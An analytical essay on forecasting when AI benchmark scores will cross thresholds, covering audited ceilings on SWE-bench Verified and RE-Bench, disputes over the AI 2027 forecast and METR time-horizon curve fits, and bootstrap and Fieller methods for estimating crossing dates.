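A larger audit pointed to a lower ceiling. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Even if the benchmark's other 362 problems were all sound, the ceiling would be about 84%.

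OpenAI noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which seemed consistent with the 84% ceiling implied by an audit. A forecaster looking at the flattening curve and the audit in February 2026 would have had good reason to predict that no model would ever reach 90%.

By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page. Vals AI gave every model the same simple tools. Ten models had scored 92% or more. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

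A score of 97% means Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 problems. If 82 problems are flawed, only 418 are sound, so it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. About a third of the problems in OpenAI's audit had tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the problem description. A model can still pass such a test if it guesses the name or already knows it.

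There is good evidence that models sometimes know details of the bugs and their fixes from training, since both are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

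An audit therefore estimates the highest score a solver can reach using only the problem description. The frontier score can pass that level through recall or lucky guesses. The audited ceiling was too low for forecasting the score, but it is still useful for judging danger, because points above it may reflect familiarity with the test more than skill at fixing software.

The same thing happened on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would suggest a ceiling of 70%. Yet the best score on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

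The way testers run the models can also make a ceiling look lower than it is. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its testing software and let models process more text. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly as a result. Some of the 13% of problems that no model had solved may have been out of reach only because of the earlier setup.

Akhtar and colleagues' term "stagnated" describes SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. They call a benchmark stagnated, rather than saturated, if its best models are statistically indistinguishable but may still be well below the ceiling. They add that the two are often hard to tell apart, because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rarely available. Their measure of saturation uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. That works for describing the present but not for forecasting, because a ceiling equal to today's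 record rules out any higher score in the future.

On SWE-bench Verified, an assumed ceiling of 100% turned out to be closer to the truth than any of the audited figures, partly because the benchmark's answers are public. Wrong answer keys might limit scores more on a private test. A forecaster who has an audit should calculate the date for both the audited ceiling and 100%. If the two dates are close, the faulty questions have little effect on the forecast. If one of them is "never", the forecast depends on whether models can pass the faulty questions, which a forecaster can't learn from a curve fitted to past scores.

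### A benchmark without a natural maximum

RE-Bench has no maximum score of 100% that a forecaster could use as the ceiling. METR, the organisation that introduced the time horizon, built it to measure how well AI agents do the engineering work of AI research. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip. METR scaled the results so that the code an agent starts with scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. An agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1, and the highest possible score depends on the task.

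METR's researchers estimated the best achievable score for each of the seven RE-Bench tasks, and forecasters have averaged these estimates. Pimpale and colleagues got an average of 1.67 and used it as the ceiling of their S-curve. Epoch AI lists maxima that range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. In a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, some of the RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that those forecasters had not considered the maximum at all.

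The average also depends on which tasks it includes. Some evaluations use only five of the seven because of problems with the other two. Across all possible sets of five, the average of Epoch AI's maxima ranges from 1.54 to 2.03.

The effect of the ceiling again depends on the threshold. Suppose the frontier score is 0.6 and the growth rate is the same for every ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.67 instead of 2, reaching a score of 1 takes about 16% longer, and reaching 1.5 takes about 42% longer. With a ceiling of 1.55, reaching 1.5 takes about twice as long as with a ceiling of 2. Refitting the curve to past scores would reduce these differences somewhat, as it did in the two-score example.

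### The RE-Bench forecast in AI 2027

A well-known forecast used the more sensitive of these two thresholds. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) was one of several analyses published in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added the time needed to close the gaps between success on the benchmark and success at real work.

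They used five of the seven tasks and defined saturation as a score of 1.5. They estimated that this is roughly what the best human would average and is higher than about 95% of recorded human attempts. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They calculated that the estimated task maxima averaged 1.67, but chose 1.5 to make sure the score was achievable.

They drew the logistic curve's ceiling from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25, instead of using 1.67, and fitted the rest of the curve to past record scores. This gave a forecast of saturation in 2026. They reported that the ceiling made little difference, since changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year.

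In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the critic titotal objected to almost every part of this. titotal fitted a logistic curve to the same scores without fixing the ceiling, and the curve was already close to its maximum. titotal did not believe this result, but offered it as proof that the scores could not determine the ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had therefore guessed the ceiling, "with basically no evidence", and fitted only the other parameters.

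titotal also rejected the claim that the ceiling made little difference. Lifland and Jurkovic had tried values between 1.75 and 2.25, all comfortably above the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the same method would have predicted that saturation would never happen.

The forecasters replied in December 2025 in AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They wrote that the context had implied they meant only changes within the range they tested, and they edited the original text to make this explicit.

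titotal was right about the mathematics, but a ceiling of 1.4 is not the most telling example. It is below both published averages of the task maxima, and below what Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human could do. The free fit is even less plausible as a forecast, since it levels off far below 1, a score that human experts have already achieved.

The crossing date is most sensitive to the ceiling between 1.5 and 1.75. The more serious problem is that the forecasters did not test their own average of 1.67, which is in this range. Their distribution gave only about a 9% chance to a ceiling of 1.67 or lower, including about a 2% chance to one below 1.5, for which the curve has no crossing date. They may have had good reasons to think that AI could exceed METR's estimates, but *Timelines Forecast* does not give any.

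titotal's last objection was that the fitted curve never entered the final simulation. The simulation drew its saturation dates from ranges that the forecasters had set themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. According to titotal, the range from the logistic fit was early 2026 to early 2027. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and withdrew the charge, but still thought most readers would assume that the fit had supplied the dates.

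AI Futures Notes conceded that the text was not fully clear but defended the use of judgment. Just below the ranges, the original had explained that the fit probably overestimated the pace, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. The reply also pointed out that the forecasters had published different ranges, which they could not have done if the fit had gone straight into the simulation. The forecasters accepted that they had combined the parts of this method badly, especially the RE-Bench part.

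Their adjustments at least made Lifland's range more realistic than the one from the fit. The fit's range reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the distribution it used mostly avoided the ceilings to which the crossing date is most sensitive. Lifland's range ended almost four years later, which leaves room for a ceiling not far above 1.5. But because that range came from judgment, readers could not work out how much of it was due to the ceiling, or how it would change with better evidence that the ceiling was 1.67 or 1.82.

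## Can the same data show both a plateau and exponential growth?

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so any plateau has to show up in the data. In 2025 and 2026, two teams studied largely the same time horizons, and one found steady exponential growth while the other found a curve already past its midpoint.

Kwa and colleagues at METR published the exponential version in March 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

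They also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Both fitted poorly. They did not fit a logistic curve, which levels off, because they had only 12 frontier models and an exponential with two parameters already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. They expected extra parameters to fit mostly noise. They added that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives much the same reason for still not using a logistic curve.

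The 96% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings. With a range that large, a rising line will explain most of the variation even if growth has slowed considerably at the end.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), published in February 2026 by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best fit had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR's appendix contains no logistic fit or midpoint date, but the researchers believed that METR had fitted a logistic curve with a midpoint far in the future, and they presented their result as a correction. The two teams actually disagree about whether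 a logistic fit to these data means anything.

### Minutes or doublings

METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes, and a curve is 20% too high for each. The errors are 0.2, 2 and 20 minutes, and their squares are 0.04, 4 and 400. The longest horizon contributes 99% of the total, so the fitted curve will follow that model closely, even if it fits the others poorly. The three errors are equal when measured in logarithms.

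The choice can change a forecast a great deal. Take three invented models, released a year apart, with horizons of 10, 60 and 150 minutes:

| Curve | Scale of the errors | Fitted horizons (minutes) | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logarithms | 12, 45, 173 | 11.2 hours |
| Exponential | minutes | 19, 54, 151 | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic | either | 10, 60, 150 | 3.0 hours |

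When fitted on a scale of minutes, the exponential almost exactly matches the newest model but gives nearly double the true value for the oldest. The logistic curve has three parameters, so it can pass through all three points on either scale. Its midpoint comes before the newest model, and it levels off at 3.1 hours. The three points are therefore compatible with both a plateau at about three hours and growth to eleven hours within a year.

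A rough reconstruction shows the effect of fitting the real data in minutes. The logistic curve that has Ge and colleagues' midpoint and passes through o1 (39 minutes, December 2024) and GPT-5 (137 minutes, August 2025) has a growth rate of about 3 per year and a ceiling of about 3.6 hours. For February 2019 it gives a horizon of about 60 microseconds, while METR's figure for GPT-2 is 2 seconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. That error is only 0.03 minutes, too small to affect a fit in minutes, but it amounts to 15 doublings, which would rule the curve out in a fit to the logarithms. A logistic curve that came close to GPT-2's figure would have to grow more slowly at first, which would make its midpoint later.

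A fit to logarithms gives the newest models no more weight than models from 2019, even though the newest are the ones that could reveal a slowdown. But least squares works best when errors are of similar size throughout, and the measurement errors in time horizons are closer to proportional to the horizon. METR (2026) puts them at about a factor of two in each direction historically, so an error of an hour is plausible for a two-hour horizon but not for a two-second one. That is a good reason to prefer logarithms, which Epoch AI also uses when it tests whether progress has sped up.

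Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others, although a logarithmic scale counts them all equally. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this when they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it risky to read a change in the pace of doubling as a change in the pace of progress.

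### Comparing the errors

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The unit must be squared minutes, because in squared hours even the logistic curve's typical error would be about five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

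The logistic curve had two advantages that make its lower error less convincing. Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise this error, while METR chose its line to minimise a different one. The logistic curve also has three parameters, one more than the exponential. Both errors were calculated on the same AI models used for the fitting, so neither measures how well a curve predicts results for a new model.

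The researchers acknowledge all this. They write that "this comparison is not fair", and that they want to offer a plausible alternative to exponential growth without ruling it out. They attribute the lack of a test to the small amount of data. But they could have used the horizon METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before their paper, or the one it published for GPT-5.2 on 4 February.

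### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single curve. They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau, which is that recent progress came from two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview in September 2024. In their model the two multiply:

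h(t) = γ1 × b(t) × (1 + γ2 × r(t))

Here h is the horizon of a model released at time t, b is the base ability, r is the reasoning ability, and γ1 and γ2 set the scale. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves, with midpoints at 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r.

A product of staggered logistic curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose each curve has a growth rate of 1. Well before either midpoint, the product of two such curves grows at a rate of 2. Between the midpoints, the older technology's curve has levelled off and the product grows at about 1. After the second midpoint, the growth rate gradually falls to zero. Ge and colleagues prove that, for any number of evenly spaced curves, the growth rate drops by about 1 with each midpoint.

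The plateau appears because the researchers' formula includes only two technologies, and a third would postpone it. They acknowledge that exponential progress ends if breakthroughs stop, and they read METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will continue. But someone who had applied the same method in early 2024, when there was only the base model to fit, would have forecast a plateau just before reasoning models arrived. The horizons of released models don't indicate whether a third technology is coming.

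The statistical support for the product is also modest. Its mean squared error of 203.69 is lower than that of METR's exponential, but it has six parameters for the horizon. When the researchers replaced both logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.67. They had fitted both versions to the successes and failures on individual tasks but compared them by squared error in minutes, which becomes very large if an exponential overshoots the last few models.

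### What later models showed

The single logistic curve failed almost immediately. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the reconstructed ceiling of 3.6 hours, though its interval included much lower values. The estimates for later models were about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The pace of growth is as hard to reconcile with the logistic curve as the level is. Relative growth on a logistic curve can only fall, but the horizon's doubling time shortened from about four and a half months between o1 and GPT-5 to about three and a third months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. No logistic curve therefore passes through all three points. Refitting would move the midpoint later, as it repeatedly did in the simulated epidemic described earlier.

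METR's original trend was also much too low. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5 onward would have put the time horizon at about 4 hours by February 2026, a third of what Claude Opus 4.6 reached.

The product of two curves is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it was also too low in February. It predicts a plateau after July, but METR's series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, too early to test that prediction. METR added a notice at that point that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

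Ge and colleagues do not appear to have responded to the newer measurements. The abstract of their conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (ICML 2026), still states that the midpoint has passed and attributes a far-off midpoint to METR. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The new title is much bolder. The earlier paper had a question as its title and described continued exponential growth as plausible.

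Data that rule out one plateau can still fit a higher one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data, using the same statistical model for each so that none benefited from having its own error measure. In this model, ability rises with the logarithm of the horizon. The four curves had ability growing in a straight line, accelerating in either of two ways, or levelling off. All four fitted about equally well, including on results left out of the fitting, but their forecasts for a horizon of one working month were far apart. The straight line reached it in September 2028 on average and one of the accelerating curves in November 2027, while the levelling curve almost never did.

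A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the early years badly. Moss refitted the curves to the whole series and found that they still fit about equally well.

### How long does a trend last?

If the data don't settle which curve is right, a forecaster needs a default. Scott Alexander offered one in May 2026 in his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential flattens eventually but denies that this makes it likely to flatten now. The essay ranks three cases in which forecasters called a plateau too early. Ge and colleagues' paper is first, followed by forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

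Three failed plateau predictions picked in hindsight cannot show how often such predictions fail. A fair count would also include the plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly and the exponentials that they extended too far. Alexander's essay includes one trend that flattened, the airspeed record. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines, each with its own limit, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to build anything faster. This pattern is similar to the one that Ge and colleagues model as a product of curves.

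Alexander's more useful argument is that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives progress, such as data centre growth and better algorithms, or admit to knowing nothing about the causes. In the second case, Alexander proposes using Lindy's Law, under which a trend is expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. AI's rapid progress began around 2019, so by this rule it should continue for about another seven years.

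The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years ends within the next s years only if that share is above T / (T + s), so the chance is

s / (T + s)

For T = 7 and s = 7 this is one half. For s = 2 it is 2/9, or 22%, the figure Alexander gives for the trend ending within two years. The seven years are a median. Alexander calls them an average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

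The forecast depends on T, and Alexander's wording undermines his choice of seven years. The essay uses "the amount of time since the last change" to forecast how long it will be until the trend changes shape. METR's trend seems to have changed around the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that METR's estimates since then imply much faster growth than the original seven-month doubling time. Korenblit fitted a line with one bend and found the bend in early 2024, though it fit only slightly better than a straight line. If T is counted from then, it was a little over two years when Alexander wrote, and the chance of a change within two more years was nearly one half.

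That change need not be a plateau. The bend in 2024 was a speed-up, and the formula doesn't predict whether the next one will be a speed-up or a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects growth to continue but return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep raising the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning once that share is already large.

The dispute matters more to a crossing date when the threshold is further away. In February 2026, with the frontier at 12 hours, the 40-hour mark that TakeOverBench uses was 1.7 doublings away, or a year at METR's original pace. The chance that the trend would change within that year was 13% if T was seven years and 33% if it was two, so the trend would probably last long enough either way. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was 3.8 doublings away, or 27 months at the same pace. The chance of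 a change over that period was 24% if T was seven years and 53% if it was two, so whether the trend was more likely than not to reach that horizon unbroken depended on the starting year a forecaster chose.

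## Why do the best fit and the bootstrap median give different dates?

The bootstrap shows how far the crossing date would move if a few models had scored a little differently or had never come out, which the point fit doesn't show. But the bootstrap median need not agree with the point fit. The two can be nearly identical or months apart, or one can be a date and the other "never". Pimpale and colleagues warned that the medians of their refits need not match the forecasts they had made from all the data.

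### The procedure

Ideally, a forecaster would rerun the history of AI many times, fit a curve to each version and see how much the crossing date varied. The bootstrap replaces those imaginary histories with random draws from the real one. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, describes it as treating the data as if they were the population. For crossing dates it works like this:

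1. Draw as many models as the original data contain, putting each one back before the next draw. Some models will turn up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Put the drawn models in order of release and keep those that beat every earlier one. These form the new frontier.
3. Fit the same kind of curve, with the same rule for the ceiling.
4. Solve for the crossing date, or record that the curve never reaches the threshold.
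5. Repeat thousands of times and sort the results. The middle one is the bootstrap median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles enclose the middle 90%.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 refits for routine use, so that two people with the same data don't get different answers because of random resampling. Extra refits reduce only this random variation and add no information to the four records.

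The virology records are few enough to list every possible draw. Four draws from four records can come out in 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways. In four of these, the same record comes up every time and there is no line to fit. The other 252 give the following dates for a score of 80%, using the log-odds fit with a ceiling of 100%:

| Records in the draw | Number of draws | Date of reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|
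| Claude Opus 4.5 missing | 78 | April to November 2026 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both present | 110 | March to August 2027 |
| GPT-4o missing, Claude Opus 4.5 present | 64 | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |

The bootstrap median falls between early May and early June 2027, and the point fit gives May 2027, so the two agree. But the bootstrap dates form three separate clumps, and a refit's clump depends entirely on whether it includes the first and last records. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap may work poorly when a result depends on few observations, as it clearly does here. The agreement between the two dates is therefore no evidence that either is reliable.

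### When only the slope is uncertain

A simpler example shows when the two dates should agree. Suppose the frontier score is 50% today, the threshold is 90% and the ceiling is 100%. On the log-odds scale, where the logistic curve is a straight line, 50% is 0 and 90% is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Statisticians call the unit of this scale a logit. If the frontier climbs k logits a year, the time to the threshold is

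T = 2.20 / k

Suppose the best estimate of k is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.4, the refitted slopes follow a normal distribution around 1.2, and today's score is known exactly. Under the best fit, the score reaches the threshold in 2.20 / 1.2, or 1.83 years. The middle 90% of the slopes lie within 1.645 standard errors of the estimate, between 0.54 and 1.86. The score reaches the threshold in 1.18 years at the steepest of these slopes and in 4.05 years at the shallowest.

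The median is also 1.83 years. A steeper slope always means an earlier date, so sorting the refits by slope also sorts them by date, and the middle slope gives the middle date. This works because only the slope varies and its distribution is symmetrical. The distribution of dates is not symmetrical. The early end of the range is about eight months before the median and the late end is more than two years after it, because a given change in the slope moves the date further when the slope is small.

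Averages don't carry over from slopes to dates in this way. In a batch of 10,000 refits, 13 or 14 will have a slope of zero or less and never reach the threshold. If the forecaster leaves those out, the waits in the rest typically average about 2.2 years. But a slope of 0.001 means a wait of 2,200 years, which by itself adds 0.22 years to the average of the whole batch, and about one batch in ten contains a positive slope at least that small. About one in a hundred contains a positive slope below 0.0001, which at least doubles the average. Running more refits doesn't help, because it also makes an extreme slope more likely. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) points out that the expected value of such a ratio does not exist when the estimates are normally distributed.

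### Why an honest range is sometimes endless

Statisticians have known how to handle a ratio with an uncertain denominator since Fieller's work, which began in 1932. Fieller's method tests each possible value of T in turn. If T is the true time to the threshold, then 2.20 − kT is zero. The estimate of that quantity is 2.20 − 1.2T, and its standard error is 0.4T. The confidence interval contains every T for which the estimate is close enough to zero:

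|2.20 − 1.2T| ≤ q × 0.4T

Here q is the number of standard errors allowed, which is 1.645 for 90% confidence. Solving for T gives a range from 2.20 / (1.2 + 0.4q) to 2.20 / (1.2 − 0.4q). At 90% this is the same 1.18 to 4.05 years as before, and at 99% it is about 1 to 13 years. When q reaches 3, the second denominator is zero and the range has no upper limit. The range is finite only if the estimated slope is more than q standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.8 instead of 0.4, even the 90% range would start at 0.87 years and have no upper limit.

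Fieller's full formula also allows for uncertainty in the numerator. If today's level had an independent standard error of 0.3 logits, or about 7 percentage points, the 90% range would be 1.10 to 4.14 years. That is hardly wider than before, so the late end of the range is mostly due to uncertainty in the slope.

For the virology records, going from a 90% range to a 95% range is enough to make the range endless. Fieller's method, with q adjusted for the small number of records, gives a 90% range of May 2026 to September 2033 for reaching a score of 80%. The 95% range runs from February 2026 to never. Both assume a ceiling of 100% and normally distributed errors around a straight line. The bootstrap's 90% range ended in mid-2031, about two years earlier, and no bootstrap percentile could have been "never", because every line through two or more of those records slopes upward.

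*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) proves that intervals with no end are unavoidable. Suppose the true slope is 0.001 logits a year, so that the threshold is 2,200 years away. No realistic data could distinguish this from a slope of 0.0001, which would put the threshold 22,000 years away, or from a slope of zero. A method whose intervals include the true date 90% of the time, whatever the slope, must therefore give endless intervals about 90% of the time when the slope is near zero. Data can also look flat by chance when the true slope is well above zero, so the method must sometimes give endless intervals then too.

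A method whose intervals are always finite therefore can't include the true value at the stated rate for every possible slope. In the worst case, its chance of including that value falls to zero. Dufour adds that bootstrapping doesn't solve this if its intervals are always finite. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) finds the same impossibility when a parameter is nearly unidentified.

Finite intervals do reasonably well when the slope is well clear of zero, and forecasters don't expect AI scores to rise by as little as a thousandth of a logit a year. The intervals are less reliable when the ceiling is uncertain. In the two-score example, a ceiling of 90.1% puts the 90% crossing years away and a ceiling of 89.9% means it never happens, yet the two curves would be almost indistinguishable up to the present. On a benchmark where a tenth of the questions might be faulty, the ceiling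 could be on either side of 90%, so a range for the date of reaching 90% should sometimes extend to never. Dufour recommends methods based on the likelihood, such as the profile likelihood described earlier, which can give a range that is open at one end.

### What to do with refits that never cross

Suppose the ceiling also varies between refits, and 30% of them have a ceiling below 90%. For those refits, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, and software typically returns an invalid value. A forecaster who sets the program to skip invalid values drops 30% of the refits, perhaps without noticing.

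For simplicity, suppose the other 70% still have a ceiling of 100% and the same spread of slopes. If the forecaster drops the refits that never cross, the median stays at 1.83 years. If the forecaster instead counts them as "never" and sorts them last, the median is the date by which 50 of every 100 refits have crossed. Only 70 of every 100 ever cross, so that date is the 71st percentile of the crossing dates (50/70). The corresponding slope is 0.97, which puts the median at 2.26 years.

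| Share of refits that never cross | Median, dropping them | Median, counting them as "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.83 years | 1.83 years |
| 10% | 1.83 years | 1.92 years |
| 30% | 1.83 years | 2.26 years |
| 45% | 1.83 years | 3.30 years |
| more than 50% | 1.83 years | never |

Dropping the refits that never reach 90% gives a median date that assumes the frontier will eventually get there, while counting them gives the date by which the frontier is as likely as not to have reached 90%. Both are sensible, but people who ask when a threshold will be crossed usually mean the second. The difference is larger for probabilities than for medians. After four years, 95% of the refits that ever cross have done so, but only 66% of all refits have. Any report of the first median should therefore include the share of refits dropped.

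Some forecasters might give the missing dates a stand-in value, such as 100 years from now. This doesn't affect the median as long as the stand-in is later than the median, but it makes the average meaningless. The average would be about 4.5 years with a stand-in of 10 years, and about 32 years with a stand-in of 100.

The 30% is the share of refits that level off below the threshold, not the probability that AI will never reach it. That share depends on how the forecaster lets the ceiling vary, and these ceilings can be far too low, as the audited ceiling for SWE-bench Verified was.

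### A frontier made of records

Rebuilding the frontier, the second step of the procedure, can on its own make the median differ from the point fit. A resampled dataset contains only models from the original data, so its frontier can match the real one or fall below it, but never rise above it. If history were rerun, the frontier could also be higher, because some company might release a better model than any that exist.

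Bickel and Freedman described the simplest version of this problem in 1981, and Horowitz sets it out. Take n random numbers between zero and an unknown limit, and use the largest as an estimate of the limit. The estimate always falls a little short. In the bootstrap, the original maximum plays the part of the limit, and a resample includes it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as n grows. So in about 63% of resamples the bootstrap shows an error of exactly zero, although the real error is never zero. Collecting more data doesn't cure this. Hesterberg says flatly that the bootstrap "fails altogether" for the maximum.

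Ten models have taken the virology test, so a resample of all ten would omit the record holder 35% of the time, and a weaker model would take its place. Suppose that in the earlier example with an uncertain slope, the best model scores 50% and the runner-up, released at about the same time, scores 42%. If the forecaster starts each refitted curve from the latest record, as TakeOverBench does, then 35% of the refits start 0.32 logits lower, which delays their dates by about three months at the central slope. No refit starts higher to offset this delay, so the median moves from 1.83 to 1.92 years, while the point fit stays the same.

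The bootstrap median can also be earlier than the best-fit date. If a draw omits an early record, the frontier starts lower and the line through it may be steeper, which makes the crossing date earlier. Resampling biases the frontier downwards, but the effect on the date depends on which records have a close runner-up.

One known remedy is to draw fewer models in each resample than the data contain. Each resample is then less likely to include the record holder, so fewer of them give an artificial error of zero. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* credits Swanepoel with working out when this succeeds for a maximum. But the theory is for large samples, and drawing three models out of ten would often leave a frontier of one or two points. Another approach is to estimate the frontier with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. *Frontier estimation and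 extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) does this, giving confidence bands for a rising frontier and applying them to data on French postal services.

How much this matters depends on what the forecaster means by the frontier. If it is the best score so far, today's frontier is known and only the trend is uncertain. The forecaster can then resample the residuals, which are the gaps between the records and the fitted line, instead of the records themselves. Each refit keeps the original release dates and adds randomly chosen residuals to the line, so no refit loses its first or last record.

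Resampling the residuals understates the uncertainty in small datasets, because a fitted line passes closer to its own data than the true line does, which makes the residuals too small. According to Hesterberg, this multiplies the spread by √((n − p)/n), for n records and p fitted parameters. With four virology records and two parameters, the factor is 0.71. Resampling gives a standard error of 0.16 for the slope, compared with 0.23 from the usual regression formula.

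### Ceilings at the limit and models from the same developer

If a forecaster limits an estimated ceiling to 100%, every refit that would otherwise have a higher one ends up at exactly 100%. If the point fit is also at that limit, the refits can only have the same ceiling or a lower one, and a lower ceiling generally means a later date. In the two-score example, suppose 40% of the refits are at the limit and 20% each have ceilings of 95%, 92% and 85%. The median date for reaching 90% is then year 2.95, over four months later than the point fit's date.

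*Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000) gives the standard example of how a limit like this makes the bootstrap fail. In the example, the true average is zero and cannot be negative, and the estimate is the sample average, or zero if the sample average is negative. Half of all samples should therefore give an estimate of exactly zero. But the share of resamples that do so depends on the original sample's average. It is about 16% if that average was one standard error above zero, and 84% if it was one below. A larger sample reduces the standard error, but the share still varies just as much from one original sample to another.

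When the bootstrap fails, it sometimes errs on the side of caution. *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997) shows that two common kinds of bootstrap interval include the true value more often than they should in its example. The same may not hold for crossing dates, where the ceiling, slope and midpoint all vary together.

Drawing models one at a time also assumes that they are independent. Models from one company share data, methods and staff, so two good models from the same developer are weaker evidence of a general trend than two from different developers. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data arose. One way to apply it here is to draw developers instead of models, and include every model from each developer drawn. METR similarly resamples whole families of related tasks for its time horizons.

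Drawing by developer mostly affects the width of the range. If it raised the standard error of the slope from 0.4 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the 90% range would grow from 1.18–4.05 years to 1.00–10.3 years, and the median would stay at 1.83. But the method needs enough developers to draw from. Three of the four virology records belong to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. Half of the draws would include both companies and give the original date of May 2027. A quarter would include only OpenAI and give June 2026, and the last quarter would include only Anthropic's single record, which is not enough to fit a line.

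### Which date to report

The case for the point fit is that the bootstrap measures the accuracy of an estimate but doesn't improve it. The refits scatter around the point fit, not the true date. If they tend to be later than the point fit, the likely reason is a bias that has also made the point fit later than the true date, so correcting for it would mean moving the date earlier. In the runner-up example, the point fit was 1.83 years and the median was 1.92, or 0.09 years later. The corrected date would be 1.74 years, so reporting the median moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Hesterberg makes this argument about the average of the refits, which has double the bias of the original estimate, but advises against routinely correcting for bias because estimates of it are themselves so variable.

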